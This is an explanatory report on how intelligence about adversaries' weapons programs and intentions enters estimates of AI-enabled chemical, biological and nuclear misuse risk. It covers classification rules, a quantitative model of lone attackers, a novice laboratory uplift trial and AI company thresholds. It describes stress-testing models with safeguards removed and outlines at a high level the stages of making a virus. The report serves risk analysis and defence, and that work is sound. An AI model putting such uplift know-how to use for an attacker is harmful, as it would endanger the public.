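# Intelligence on Adversaries' Weapons Programs and Intentions in Estimates of AI Misuse Risk

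## What is the difference between secret weapons knowledge and secret intelligence about adversaries?

Companies that build advanced AI systems test whether those systems could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. These tests measure what a system can do, but the danger also depends on who wants such a weapon, how far they would get without the AI system, and how many of them would try. Governments collect secret intelligence on these questions. They also hold secret knowledge about how the weapons work. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "classified", but access to one does not necessarily bring access to the other.

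Technical weapons knowledge is knowledge of how to make, improve or deliver a weapon, whoever holds it. Adversary intelligence is information about which states, groups or people want such weapons, what they possess and what they plan. For example, a production method is technical weapons knowledge, while the name of the institute using it and the fact that a minister ordered the work are adversary intelligence.

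### A number in someone's head

*Subjective and Objective Secrets*, a chapter on the principles of classification hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, distinguishes two kinds of secret. A "subjective" secret is a decision, such as the date of an invasion. It fits in a few words, anyone can understand it, its owner can change it at the last moment, and it expires when the invasion begins. An "objective" secret is a fact of nature or a technique. It usually takes long reports to set down and a specialist to understand, and other scientists can discover it independently if they ask the right question. The chapter illustrates the distinction with an example that the American physicist Louis Ridenour gave a Senate committee in February 1946. He said that if he thought of a number and kept it to himself, nobody could find it out unless he told them, but if he kept secret how much uranium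 a bomb needed, others could still work it out without his help.

Technical weapons knowledge is objective in this sense. Intelligence about adversaries mostly concerns other people's subjective secrets. The rival hides its program, and the agency that has found the program hides that it knows and, above all, how it knows.

Governments keep weapons knowledge and intelligence about adversaries secret for different reasons. They guard a weapon design because someone could use it, and a report on a rival's program because it could expose an informant or alert the rival that someone is reading its messages. The Information Security Oversight Office's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), which contains President Barack Obama's rules for classifying information, lists "intelligence sources or methods" and the development, production or use of weapons of mass destruction as separate grounds for secrecy.

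Weapons knowledge and adversary intelligence also age differently. A weapons method that works will keep working, but a count of a rival's warheads may be out of date within a year. What stays secret in adversary intelligence is mostly the identity of the source, which can remain sensitive for a lifetime. The order normally limits classification to 25 years at the outset, but it exempts information that would reveal a human source and the key design concepts of weapons of mass destruction.

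According to FAS, an outsider can get a subjective secret only through espionage or a leak. This is true of the date of an invasion, but a weapons program is harder to hide because it needs buildings, purchases and staff, which outsiders can sometimes detect. Still, nobody can work out a government's decision from first principles. An AI system that improves at science may come closer to technical weapons knowledge that nobody gave it, but skill in chemistry will not tell it whether a particular group has decided to attack.

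### The Manhattan Project

The American program that built the first atomic bombs had secrets of both kinds. General Leslie Groves, who ran it, described the technical ones to a House committee in October 1945, in testimony that FAS reproduces. He said some of the knowledge behind the bomb was established science that had never been secret. Other parts were solutions to a very large number of practical problems, which he said other nations could also solve if they spent the money, labor and time. He thought the biggest secret was the skill of American workers and managers, which he did not expect another country to match quickly. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949, less than four years later, with help from spies inside the American project.

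The existence of the program was a much simpler secret. A single sentence that anyone could understand would have revealed it. It stayed secret until August 6, 1945, when President Harry Truman announced that the United States had dropped an atomic bomb on Hiroshima. The production methods stayed secret long after that.

Knowing how to build an atomic bomb did not show the Americans who else was building one. By 1944 their physicists probably understood the problem better than anyone else, but they could not deduce from physics how far Germany had got, so the Army sent a mission, code-named Alsos, into Europe to look for German laboratories, papers and scientists.

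The same distinction applies to the Soviet biological weapons program, whose size the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024) calls shocking. The methods its scientists used to produce their agents are technical weapons knowledge. The fact that Moscow ran the program after signing the 1972 treaty against such weapons is adversary intelligence, and a foreign government could act on it without knowing anything about the production methods.

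### A report on a rival's stockpile

Some documents contain both kinds of secret. For example, an intelligence report on a rival's nuclear arsenal might say how many weapons the rival has, where it stores its plutonium, how much plutonium is in each weapon and how powerful the explosion would be. American officials treat these facts differently. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 puts data on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons in a separate category, Restricted Data. Officials can remove intelligence on foreign nuclear programs from that category so that intelligence agencies can share it more easily, and since 2010 they have labeled this material Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information (TFNI). The Department of Energy's training briefing *Transclassified Foreign Nuclear Information* (2012) explains to officials how to sort the facts. The table compares the department's examples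 with the two kinds of secret.

| Item in the report | Kind of secret | American category |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint of a weapon | Technical weapons knowledge | TFNI |
| Amount of plutonium in a weapon | Technical weapons knowledge | TFNI |
| Explosive yield | Technical weapons knowledge, because yield reveals something about design | TFNI |
| Number of weapons | Adversary intelligence | Ordinary national security information |
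| Location of a secret plutonium store | Adversary intelligence | Ordinary national security information |
| An American weapons expert's analysis of the design | Technical weapons knowledge, now partly American | Possibly Restricted Data again |

The last row is unusual because the person best placed to judge whether a rival's design would work is someone who knows American designs, and the judgment may give away some of that knowledge. The special label exists for a similar reason. The Department of Energy explains in the preamble to its rule on *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) that information about a foreign program may match American weapons data, so officials must never let it become public automatically.

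Intelligence about a foreign weapon may also be classified to protect its source. If a Secret detail about the weapon came from a Top Secret source, the whole document becomes Top Secret. Even if an official decides that a design feature is harmless and removes the TFNI marking, the document may stay classified to protect whoever supplied the information. TFNI also covers groups other than states, since the Department of Energy includes "subnational entities" in its definition. But it applies only to nuclear information, so officials use the broader categories of the 2009 order for chemical and biological weapons.

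### Capability, intent, baseline and uplift

A threat actor is a state, group or individual that might carry out an attack. Capability is what the actor is able to do with the skills, money and materials it has. Intent is what the actor wants or has decided to do, and is usually harder to observe. Technical weapons knowledge is only part of capability. As FAS points out, a country that knows a method also needs industrial skill and particular materials to use it, and governments guard those with export controls as well as secrecy.

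The baseline is how likely an actor is to succeed without the AI system under assessment, and marginal uplift is how much the system raises that chance. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, a 2025 report from the research organisation GovAI, Luca Righetti estimates that about 1% of people with a bachelor's degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics could make a virus in a laboratory today. He then assumes, for the sake of the model, a future AI system that raises the share to 11%. For that one step, the baseline is 1% and the marginal uplift is ten percentage points. Both figures rest on his judgment.

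The same imagined system helps different groups by different amounts. Among holders of doctorates in laboratory biology, Righetti's share rises from 20% to 40%. Among people with neither kind of degree, it rises from 0.1% to 1%. The doctorate holders gain the most in percentage points but the least relative to where they started. An uplift figure therefore means little without knowing which actor it describes and what that actor could already do.

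Before officials classify a technical fact, they need to know whether adversaries already have it or could easily get it, which FAS describes as especially troublesome to determine. Decisions to keep weapons knowledge secret therefore depend partly on intelligence about adversaries, as does any claim that an AI system has given a rival new information.

### Four types of threat actor

Lone individuals rely on their own skills and savings. Small groups pool a few people's skills. Well-funded groups can pay for premises, equipment and trained staff over several years, as the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo did before its sarin attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995. States can also use national laboratories, armed forces, and the legal power to keep all of it secret. These categories are approximate, since a state may arm a group and a rich individual may hire a group.

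What an analyst can learn about potential attackers depends on whether they are individuals or states. Righetti models lone individuals together with very small groups and leaves state misuse for separate analysis. He applies a tiny yearly rate of attempts to each of three populations: about 150,000 biologists with laboratory doctorates, 20 million people with science or engineering degrees, and 200 million others. Analysts could not spy on 220 million people, but estimating a rate doesn't require it. A rate is much less useful for states, because there are fewer than two hundred of them, only some have ever run such weapons programs, and the baseline for each is whatever its own scientists have already achieved, which it keeps secret.

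In *The Weapons of Mass Destruction AI Security Gap* (2026), Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson argue that AI safety work fixates on the lone attacker with a pandemic virus and leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". They also argue that AI companies lack the classified intelligence to understand those threats. CNAS offers some support for the existing emphasis. It judges that states are unlikely to launch large biological attacks in the near term, because the weapons are unwieldy and imprecise, while non-state actors have a record of trying. But that judgment covers only the use of biological weapons. Hersman and Nelson are also concerned about chemical weapons and explosives, and a state that gains a new capability matters even if it never attacks.

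### How an intelligence agency reaches a judgment

An intelligence agency seldom has a single document that settles whether a state has a weapons program. Analysts combine informants' reports, intercepted messages, satellite images and published material, any of which may be mistaken or planted. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to consider all the relevant information available, describe how good their sources are, distinguish what the sources reported from their own assumptions and judgments, and examine other explanations.

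Analysts must also express likelihood in fixed terms. "Almost no chance" means 1 to 5%, "very unlikely" 5 to 20%, "unlikely" 20 to 45%, "roughly even chance" 45 to 55%, "likely" 55 to 80%, "very likely" 80 to 95% and "almost certain" 95 to 99%. Confidence describes how solid the basis for the judgment is, and analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An agency might write that a country is likely to have an active program, and then, in a new sentence, that it has low confidence in this because the judgment rests on one defector.

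These terms are hard to use in a risk calculation. According to the National Intelligence University, the directive did not define the confidence levels, and analysts and agencies have used them inconsistently. The likelihood scale is also coarse for events as unlikely as CBRN attacks, because its lowest term goes down only to 1%. Righetti puts the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker at 0.15% without AI help and about 1% with the hypothetical system he considers. Almost all of that sevenfold rise falls below the bottom of the scale.

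Outsiders usually see only a shortened version of a classified report, if they see any. Under the Information Security Oversight Office's published order, officials should, where practicable, move the secret parts into a classified addendum or prepare the text for release at the lowest possible classification. One method is the tear line, the point in a classified report below which the text is written for release at a lower classification. Hersman (2026), in *Before the Next Mythos Moment*, considers tear lines essential to any scheme for sharing threat information with AI companies, because few of their staff will ever hold clearances. Readers of the shortened version may get the judgment without the sourcing they need to weigh it.

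When people propose giving AI companies classified help, they may mean either kind of secret. CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, recommends that agencies share threat intelligence, chiefly on cyberattacks, where this would not reveal sources or methods. It also recommends that government laboratories continue testing models against classified chemical and biological datasets. Those tests can show that a model gives a dangerous answer, but not whether anyone who wants that answer lacks it. An estimate of AI misuse has to combine the number of threat actors, what they can already do, how often they try, and how much the AI system adds. The question is which of these quantities can't be estimated without adversary intelligence.

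## Where do adversaries' programs and intentions enter an estimate of AI misuse risk?

They enter mostly through two numbers: how often anyone attempts an attack, and how far the attacker would get without AI. An analyst can write the harm that an AI system adds in a year as a product, work it out separately for each type of threat actor, and add up the results:

> added harm per year = number of actors × attempt rate × (chance of success with AI − chance of success without AI) × harm from a successful attack

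The attempt rate is the number of serious attempts per person, or per group, in a year. The part in brackets is the marginal uplift. Suppose a type has a million members, one in a million of them makes an attempt each year, AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 11%, and a success kills 100,000 people. AI then adds an expected 1 × 0.10 × 100,000 = 10,000 deaths a year. If half as many people try, the estimate falls to 5,000, even though the AI system is the same.

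| Term | What laboratory tests can measure | What depends on adversary intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Number of actors | Nothing | Little for individuals, because education statistics give a rough count. For states and organized groups, which of them have the means |
| Attempt rate | Nothing | Who has decided to seek a weapon, and how many plots ended before the public heard of them |
| Chance of success with AI | How well volunteers do parts of the work with the system's help | Whether real attackers have the volunteers' skill, money and patience |
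| Chance of success without AI | How well volunteers do with only the internet | What the actor already has |
| Harm | Very little | Which weapon and target the actor has in mind |

A laboratory trial comes closest to measuring the part in brackets. Researchers give one group of volunteers the AI system and another group only the internet, and the difference between the groups' results is an estimate of uplift. But attackers can keep working for longer than a trial lasts. Righetti estimates that of people who put in one month of work on such a weapon, about a third would continue for three months and 8% for a year. The median expert he surveyed thought that a science graduate would have a 0.8% chance of making a virus after three months and 7% after a year. Combining these estimates, he calculates that 63% of the graduates' chance of success today comes from the few who would last at least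 a year, and a three-month trial gives little information about them.

*Towards Risk Analysis of the Impact of AI* (2024) sets up a similar comparison for biological attacks. It lists possible attacks, pairs each with a version in which the attacker uses AI, and splits every attack into six steps, from forming the intent to releasing the pathogen. The paper concludes that the data needed to quantify the difference do not exist, so analysts have to rely on expert judgment. Its illustrative table rates forming the intent as a step that takes little time, money or knowledge. That is true for any one person, but the rating doesn't show how many people form the intent.

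### Threat, vulnerability and consequence

American officials used a formula for terrorism risk long before one was needed for AI. It multiplies threat (the probability of an attack) by vulnerability (the probability that the attack succeeds) and consequence (the damage if it does). The Department of Homeland Security has used methods based on it to decide which infrastructure to protect. The AI formula rearranges the same parts. The number of actors times the attempt rate is the threat, the chance of success is the vulnerability, and the subtraction isolates what AI changes.

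Cox (2008), in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”*, objects that the formula's inputs are subjective and that it ignores correlations between them. Suppose, for example, that guards leave a site unprotected on half of all days, and that an attacker strikes on half of all days. Multiplying gives a 25% chance of a successful attack on a given day. If the attacker knows the guards' timetable and strikes only on unprotected days, the true figure is 50%. An estimate of AI misuse would be too low for the same reason if the people most able to make a weapon were also the most likely to try, and the analyst used one average attempt rate for everyone.

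Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, think the more basic mistake is to treat attackers like earthquakes, because an attacker can read the defender's assessment and respond to it. Publishing a ranking of the most likely attacks makes the ranking wrong if the attacker avoids those attacks because he expects the defender to be ready for them.

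Their main example has two targets. An attack has a 30% chance of success on A and a 60% chance on B, and a successful attack on an undefended target kills a million people. The defender can protect one target heavily, which cuts the deaths there to 100,000, or protect both lightly, which cuts them to 200,000 at either. In the usual analysis, the attacker chooses B, where his odds are better, so the defender should protect only B. But if the attacker can find out in advance whether the attack on B would work, there is a 40% chance that he learns it would fail and switches to A. Protecting only B then saves 540,000 lives on average, and protecting both saves 576,000. An AI company that blocks help with one pathogen and ignores the others is in a similar position to the defender who protects only B.

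Brown and Cox still think a defender should calculate, by listing all the attack probabilities consistent with what the defender knows and choosing the defense with the least bad worst case. Intelligence on adversaries helps by ruling out some of those probabilities.

### Righetti's model of lone attackers

Righetti's model covers attempts by lone attackers to start an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. He defines lone attackers as one to five people acting without direction from a state or terrorist organization. He compares the present with a future in which an AI system passes two tests. In a randomized trial, it enables an extra 10% of science graduates to make an influenza virus in a laboratory within three months. It also helps graduates write attack plans that judges chosen by American national security officials rate satisfactory. He estimates the risk before the system's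 developer adds any safeguards.

The table gives his rounded central values. Where AI changes a value, an arrow points from the present value to the value in the AI scenario. He based the attempt rates on past cases, other kinds of rare violence and a survey of forecasters. The bottom row is the product of the four rows above it.

| | Biologists with laboratory doctorates | People with science or engineering degrees | Others |
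|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Could make a virus in a laboratory | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Of those, could also overcome practical obstacles, such as avoiding the police | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Attempts per million people per year | 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
| Chance per year of an attack with a working virus | 0.6% → 1.2% | 0.16% → 3.4% | 0.05% → 1.0% |

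Adding the three groups gives a yearly chance of attack of about 0.8% without AI and 5.7% with it. Righetti judges that about one release in five would start an epidemic, so the yearly chance of an epidemic is about 0.16% without AI and 1.1% with it. His published figures, 0.15% and 1.05%, differ slightly because they come from 100,000 simulations that draw each value from a range.

In the published results, the number of people able to engineer a virus rises elevenfold, from about 89,000 to 981,000, but the chance of an epidemic rises only sevenfold because most of the newly able people belong to the groups that attempt attacks least often. Using the rounded values, biologists with doctorates, who are fewer than one in a thousand of the people in the model, account for about three quarters of the risk today and about a fifth in the AI scenario.

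Righetti assumes that an epidemic would kill about 2.5 million people, and he estimates 2,000 expected deaths a year without AI and 14,000 with it. These are long-run averages, because the chance of such an epidemic without AI is only about 0.15% a year, or one in 670, and nearly every year has none. The 2,000 is also the median of the simulations, and it is lower than the 3,750 that comes from multiplying 0.15% by 2.5 million. The median is lower than the average when outcomes are this skewed, so someone who cares about average deaths should probably treat the published figures as low.

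The uncertainty is very large. Righetti gives 90% credible intervals, ranges that he thinks are 90% likely to contain the true value:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| People able to engineer a virus | 89,000 (23,000 to 405,000) | 981,000 (206,000 to 4.9 million) |
| Chance of an epidemic per year | 0.15% (0.02% to 1.4%) | 1.05% (0.15% to 13%) |
| Expected deaths per year | 2,000 (146 to 35,000) | 14,000 (1,200 to 305,000) |

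For both the chance of an epidemic and expected deaths, the top of the range without AI is higher than the central estimate with AI. This does not mean that AI might make no difference, because much of the uncertainty affects both columns. If people attempt attacks more often than Righetti thinks, for example, the estimated chance of an epidemic is too low in both.

Six subject experts and five superforecasters (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) reviewed the model in March and April 2025. Righetti advised them to spend about five hours on it and paid the experts $1,000 each and the forecasters $400. The group's median yearly chance was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and its median for expected deaths rose from 2,000 a year without AI to 8,000 with it. These figures are close to Righetti's own, but the reviewers had read a draft containing his estimates and reasons,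 which probably drew their answers toward his. The six experts alone gave a much smaller increase, from 5,000 deaths a year without AI to 7,000 with it. Individual answers varied widely, and for some values, some reviewers' ranges did not overlap.

### Changing the attempt rate

The attempt rate is one of the least certain values in the model. Righetti's intervals for the doctorate holders and for the graduates run from a tenth of his central value to ten times it, and he expects the attempt rate to be harder to pin down through future research than the other values. He notes that government agencies with private information may be better able to estimate it.

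He values each death at about $8.75 million, a figure from the US Federal Emergency Management Agency, so 12,000 extra deaths a year come to about $105 billion. The next table multiplies all the attempt rates by the same factor and keeps his other values unchanged.

| Attempt rate compared with Righetti's | Chance per year without AI | Chance per year with AI | Added deaths per year | Added cost per year |
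|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 0.015% | 0.105% | 1,200 | $10.5 billion |
| Half | 0.075% | 0.525% | 6,000 | $52.5 billion |
| The same | 0.15% | 1.05% | 12,000 | $105 billion |
| Double | 0.3% | 2.1% | 24,000 | $210 billion |
| Ten times | 1.5% | 10.5% | 120,000 | $1.05 trillion |

The chance with AI is seven times the chance without it in every row, because the attempt rate multiplies both and cancels out of the ratio. The added cost rises a hundredfold from the top row to the bottom.

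This matters for company rules that refer to an amount of harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, which sets out the capabilities the company guards against, defines severe harm as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Righetti treats $100 billion as the threshold and concludes that his scenario meets it, but the margin is only 5%. If people attempt attacks 10% less often than he estimates, the scenario falls short, and with the reviewers' median estimates it reaches only about half the threshold. On a strict reading of "hundreds of billions", his own central estimate also falls short.

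It is also debatable whether the definition should apply to a yearly average. An epidemic that killed 2.5 million people would be severe harm on any reading, but people could disagree about how probable it would have to be before a company acted. The wording may also change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI was revising the framework.

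Whether an estimate needs adversary intelligence therefore depends on the question. Laboratory trials and population statistics can give a rough answer to whether an AI system makes lone attacks several times more likely. Determining whether the added harm is above $100 billion, or whether it justifies an expensive safeguard, also requires the attempt rate. Brown and Cox point out that information has no value if it cannot change a decision. A company that would add a safeguard even at $10 billion a year has little reason to seek a better estimate of the attempt rate, unlike one that would act only at $100 billion.

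The ratio stays the same only if the attempt rates of all three groups change by the same factor. If doctorate holders try ten times as often as Righetti assumes and the other groups' rates are unchanged, the sevenfold increase shrinks to about 2.6-fold, because more of the danger then comes from people who can already do the work. If doctorate holders try a tenth as often, the increase grows to about seventeenfold. So even the ratio depends on the mix of people who want to carry out such an attack, though not on their total number.

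### Could AI raise the attempt rate?

The formula at the start of this section uses the same attempt rate with and without AI. If AI changes the rate, the analyst has to multiply out the whole chain twice, once with each rate, and subtract.

Righetti doubles the attempt rate for people without doctorates when they have AI, reasoning that more people will try something if they know an AI system makes success much more likely. Someone who would probably not bother with a year of work for a 1% chance of success might try if they expected three months of work and a 20% chance. He gives no evidence that the increase would be exactly twofold. With the old attempt rates, the rounded values give a chance of about 0.7% a year with AI instead of 1.1%, so nearly half of the increase that the model attributes to AI comes from a guess about intent.

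The two effects also multiply each other. When Righetti raises only the graduates' chance of success in the laboratory, to 10%, expected deaths stay below 10,000 a year, and when he raises only their attempt rate, to one per million, they stay below 33,000. When he raises both, expected deaths pass 100,000 a year.

AI may not have this effect. Most people who plan mass violence do not want to start an epidemic, which could kill their own supporters, and they have easier methods. An AI system that helps with many kinds of attack could draw people toward the simpler ones. According to work that Righetti cites, the COVID-19 pandemic does not seem to have made biological weapons more prominent for al-Qaeda or Islamic State, even though it showed everyone what a virus can do. He adds that lone attackers may behave differently.

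Better information can discourage attackers and still raise the chance of a successful attack. In the example with two targets, the attacker always strikes if he can't do research. If he can find out in advance whether each attack would work, he gives up when both would fail, so the chance that he strikes drops to 72%. Brown and Cox describe this as the lowest risk for the defender, but on their own figures every attack that goes ahead now succeeds, so the chance of a successful attack rises from 60% to 72%. An AI system that honestly told would-be attackers which plans were hopeless might also lead to fewer attempts but more successes, and an agency that counted only plots would miss the increase in successes.

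No laboratory trial can measure this effect, because the organizers tell the volunteers what to attempt. The evidence would have to come from people who decided that for themselves.

### A state that already has the weapon

For a state, the number of actors is one, and the attempt rate becomes a yes-or-no question of whether its leaders have decided, or will decide, to make an attempt.

Suppose an AI system would raise a state's chance of building a certain biological weapon within five years from 20% to 50% if the state started from nothing. If the state wants the weapon and has not started work on it, the uplift is 30 percentage points. If it already has the weapon, the uplift for that weapon is zero. If its leaders don't want the weapon, the attempt rate is zero, so the uplift adds no harm unless they change their minds. The AI system would get the same score on a laboratory test in all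 three cases.

An analyst without secret intelligence might think there is a 60% chance that the state has the weapon, a 30% chance that it wants the weapon but lacks it, and a 10% chance that it has no interest. The average uplift is then 0.3 × 30, or nine percentage points. That is a reasonable figure for a bet, but the true uplift is either zero or 30 points. An average works for millions of individuals because errors about particular people mostly cancel out, which cannot happen with a single state.

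This is partly why Righetti chose to study people without expert training. He argues that if an actor can probably already make a dangerous virus, AI may add little in the near future, and he cites a 2016 assessment by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific that states often have the ability to do this kind of work. But state programs have varied greatly in size. By the estimates he quotes, South Africa spent about $30 million on its biological weapons program and Iraq about $80 million, while the United States spent about $700 million and the Soviet Union about $35 billion. A program on the South African scale may have had much more to gain from outside help than the Soviet one, a difference that a single baseline for all states would hide.

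The result of zero applies only to the weapon the state already has. The same state may want a different agent, a better way to deliver the one it has, or a smaller and less visible workforce, and AI could help with any of these. To set the state's baseline, an analyst therefore needs to know not only that it has a weapons program but also which weapons the program has finished and where it is stuck. Those details are among the facts a state tries hardest to hide.

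## How do AI developers set the baseline for uplift now?

AI developers mostly set the baseline as what a person with a stated level of skill achieves with the internet and no AI model. They can measure this by testing volunteers, whereas outsiders can seldom see where a state's weapons program is stuck. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, argues in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that developers should compare a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which in this case is the internet.

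Anthropic's early trials were mostly exercises on paper. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Biodefense experts graded the plans. People who used the Claude 4 models of 2025 scored much higher and made substantially fewer critical errors. A similar experiment in 2023 had found no significant difference, and Anthropic thinks the models have improved a lot since then.

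A good plan can still fail in the laboratory. In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic laboratory tasks, some with Claude and some with only the internet, and saw no sign of uplift. The internet-only group did surprisingly well. Because eight people were too few to settle much, Anthropic co-sponsored a larger study through the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit. The same two organizations funded the trial described in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026).

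### A trial with 153 novices

The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025 in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had no more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant techniques. Everyone took safety training and a four-hour course on using AI models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned them to two groups. The control group of 76 could use the internet, and the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous questions.

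To keep AI away from the control group, the researchers blocked chatbots and AI summaries in search engines. They let participants read discussion forums but not post on them, and they blocked email and messaging so nobody could ask a friend. Four of the 76 later said they had occasionally used AI anyway, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its known genetic sequence. The virus was harmless and is used by researchers in gene therapy. For each task, the researchers stated the goal but not the method, and participants had to choose their own materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try as often as they liked during 39 four-hour sessions. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them.

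The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Because so few people succeeded, the result is compatible with anything from AI cutting the chance of success to about a quarter to AI more than doubling it (95% confidence interval for the ratio, 0.24 to 2.62).

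After the trial, Hong and colleagues therefore added a statistical model that pooled the results from all five tasks. They estimate that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that AI helps at all. The estimate for completing the whole core sequence is slightly lower, at 1.32 times, and its interval also includes no effect.

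Other results suggest that AI helped somewhat. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 stages tracked, and on average they succeeded at growing cells about six days earlier. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7% of those with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 62.5% of those without it. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended wrong materials for the assembly task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

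The models of mid-2025 did not enable most novices to do this work in eight weeks, but the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the success rate they saw in the control group, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. If the true effect were at the top of the interval, AI would raise the success rate from 6.6% to about 17%. That increase of nearly 11 percentage points is about as large as the ten points that Luca Righetti, one of the trial's two senior authors, assumed in his model of lone attackers.

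Before the trial, a panel of subject experts and superforecasters predicted that 12% of the control group, who had only the internet, would complete the core tasks, almost twice the share who did. Growing cells, however, was much easier than the researchers had expected. If experts can be wrong by almost a factor of two about what undergraduates can do in a laboratory, their unaided guesses about a secret program deserve even less trust.

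### Do novices stand in well for lone attackers?

Some differences between the novices and real attackers made success easier for the novices, and others made it harder. They had a fully equipped laboratory and did not need to buy materials or hide. But they were forbidden to study the subject at home and earned an hourly wage whether or not they succeeded, while a fanatic might work nights for a year. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

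Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers rely too much on the difficulty of hands-on work as a barrier. They cite a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and they report that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on producing a live virus. The bomber's case is good evidence that a determined person can acquire practical skills, but he did so without these models. His case therefore raises the baseline for determined people and does not show how much AI adds. The conversations with the models had no comparison group, and nobody tried the instructions in a laboratory.

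Participants' skill with AI also affects the result, and that skill changes over time. In the trial, people who used the models more did not do better at growing cells, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image to the model. Hong and colleagues suspect that the novices did not know how to use the models effectively. A trial with the same laboratory and tasks but more practiced users might find a larger effect, even with the same models.

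### Which actors do the company rules name?

AI companies set thresholds, the levels of capability at which a model needs stronger safeguards. The wording of a threshold determines whose baseline is used to measure uplift. METR, a research organization that evaluates AI models, collected the rules of twelve companies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), but some of those rules have since changed. The table below gives the current versions for three companies, based on METR's collection, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) and a commentary titled *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*.

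| Company and version | Threshold | Actor | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 3.4 (July 2026) | Known chemical or biological weapons | Individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds, such as a science degree | No explicit one |
| Anthropic, 3.4 | Novel chemical or biological weapons | A well-resourced team | The same team with only the best AI models of 2023, which would need to recruit a world-leading specialist |
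| OpenAI, 2 (April 2025) | High | Novices with a basic relevant technical background | The tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, 2 | Critical | An expert developing a highly dangerous novel threat, or the model working without people | No explicit one |
| Google DeepMind, 3.1 (April 2026) | Tracked level (significant harm) and critical level (severe harm) | Actors with low to medium resources | For the critical level in version 3.0, a world without generative AI |

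OpenAI was still applying its framework in August 2026, when it announced that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in one of its models. In *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (Axios, 2026), Helen King, a vice president at Google DeepMind, said the company had not yet reached a critical capability level.

Where these companies give a date or a condition for the comparison, they choose a time before today's models. A company that instead compared each model only with the one before it could miss a large total increase. If five successive models each raised an attacker's chance of success by 30%, every step would look modest, but the chance would end up 3.7 times as high.

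Companies sometimes use the more lenient comparison when they decide whether to release a model. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), a model that has reached a misuse threshold can still be acceptable if its safeguards reduce the remaining risk enough. In judging this, the company considers what other public models can do, because releasing its own model probably adds little risk if a similar one with few safeguards is already available. It also considers how often related events have happened and how severe they were. Of all these rules, this comes closest to using an attempt rate, but it covers only attempts that somebody noticed.

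None of the three companies states how much help is too much. Anthropic's rules refer to "significantly" helping people and OpenAI's to "meaningful" assistance. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objects that OpenAI's High threshold could mean enabling 0.01% of novices or all of them. Among the 20 million people with science or engineering degrees in Righetti's model, those shares would be 2,000 people and all 20 million. Because the thresholds are so vague, it is also impossible to say whether the 1.4-fold effect in the novice trial would cross them.

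A company may not need to settle on a baseline. In 2025 Anthropic applied stronger safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help novices, and it now applies them to its most capable models by default. Under such a policy, measuring the novice baseline more precisely would change the company's decision only if the result justified removing the safeguards.

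Anthropic's threshold no longer mentions state programs. Its version history (Anthropic, 2026) records that in March 2025 it added a threshold for AI that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". By the spring of 2026 the threshold referred to "moderately resourced expert-backed teams" and damage far beyond that of COVID-19, according to *CB Threat Models*, a summary by an outsider. Anthropic revised it again in May, and it now covers weapons that could do damage comparable to COVID-19 or worse. Its example of a well-resourced team is a program with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic and OpenAI limit these thresholds to chemical and biological weapons, while Google DeepMind includes radiological and nuclear ones.

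A state program could still count as a well-resourced team. South Africa's former biological weapons program would fit Anthropic's example, but the Soviet one was far larger. Anthropic says in a footnote that it focuses on teams that "would be realistic for real-world threat actors". Deciding which teams are realistic requires a judgment about adversaries, and the policy cites no evidence for that judgment.

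### The evidence on well-resourced actors

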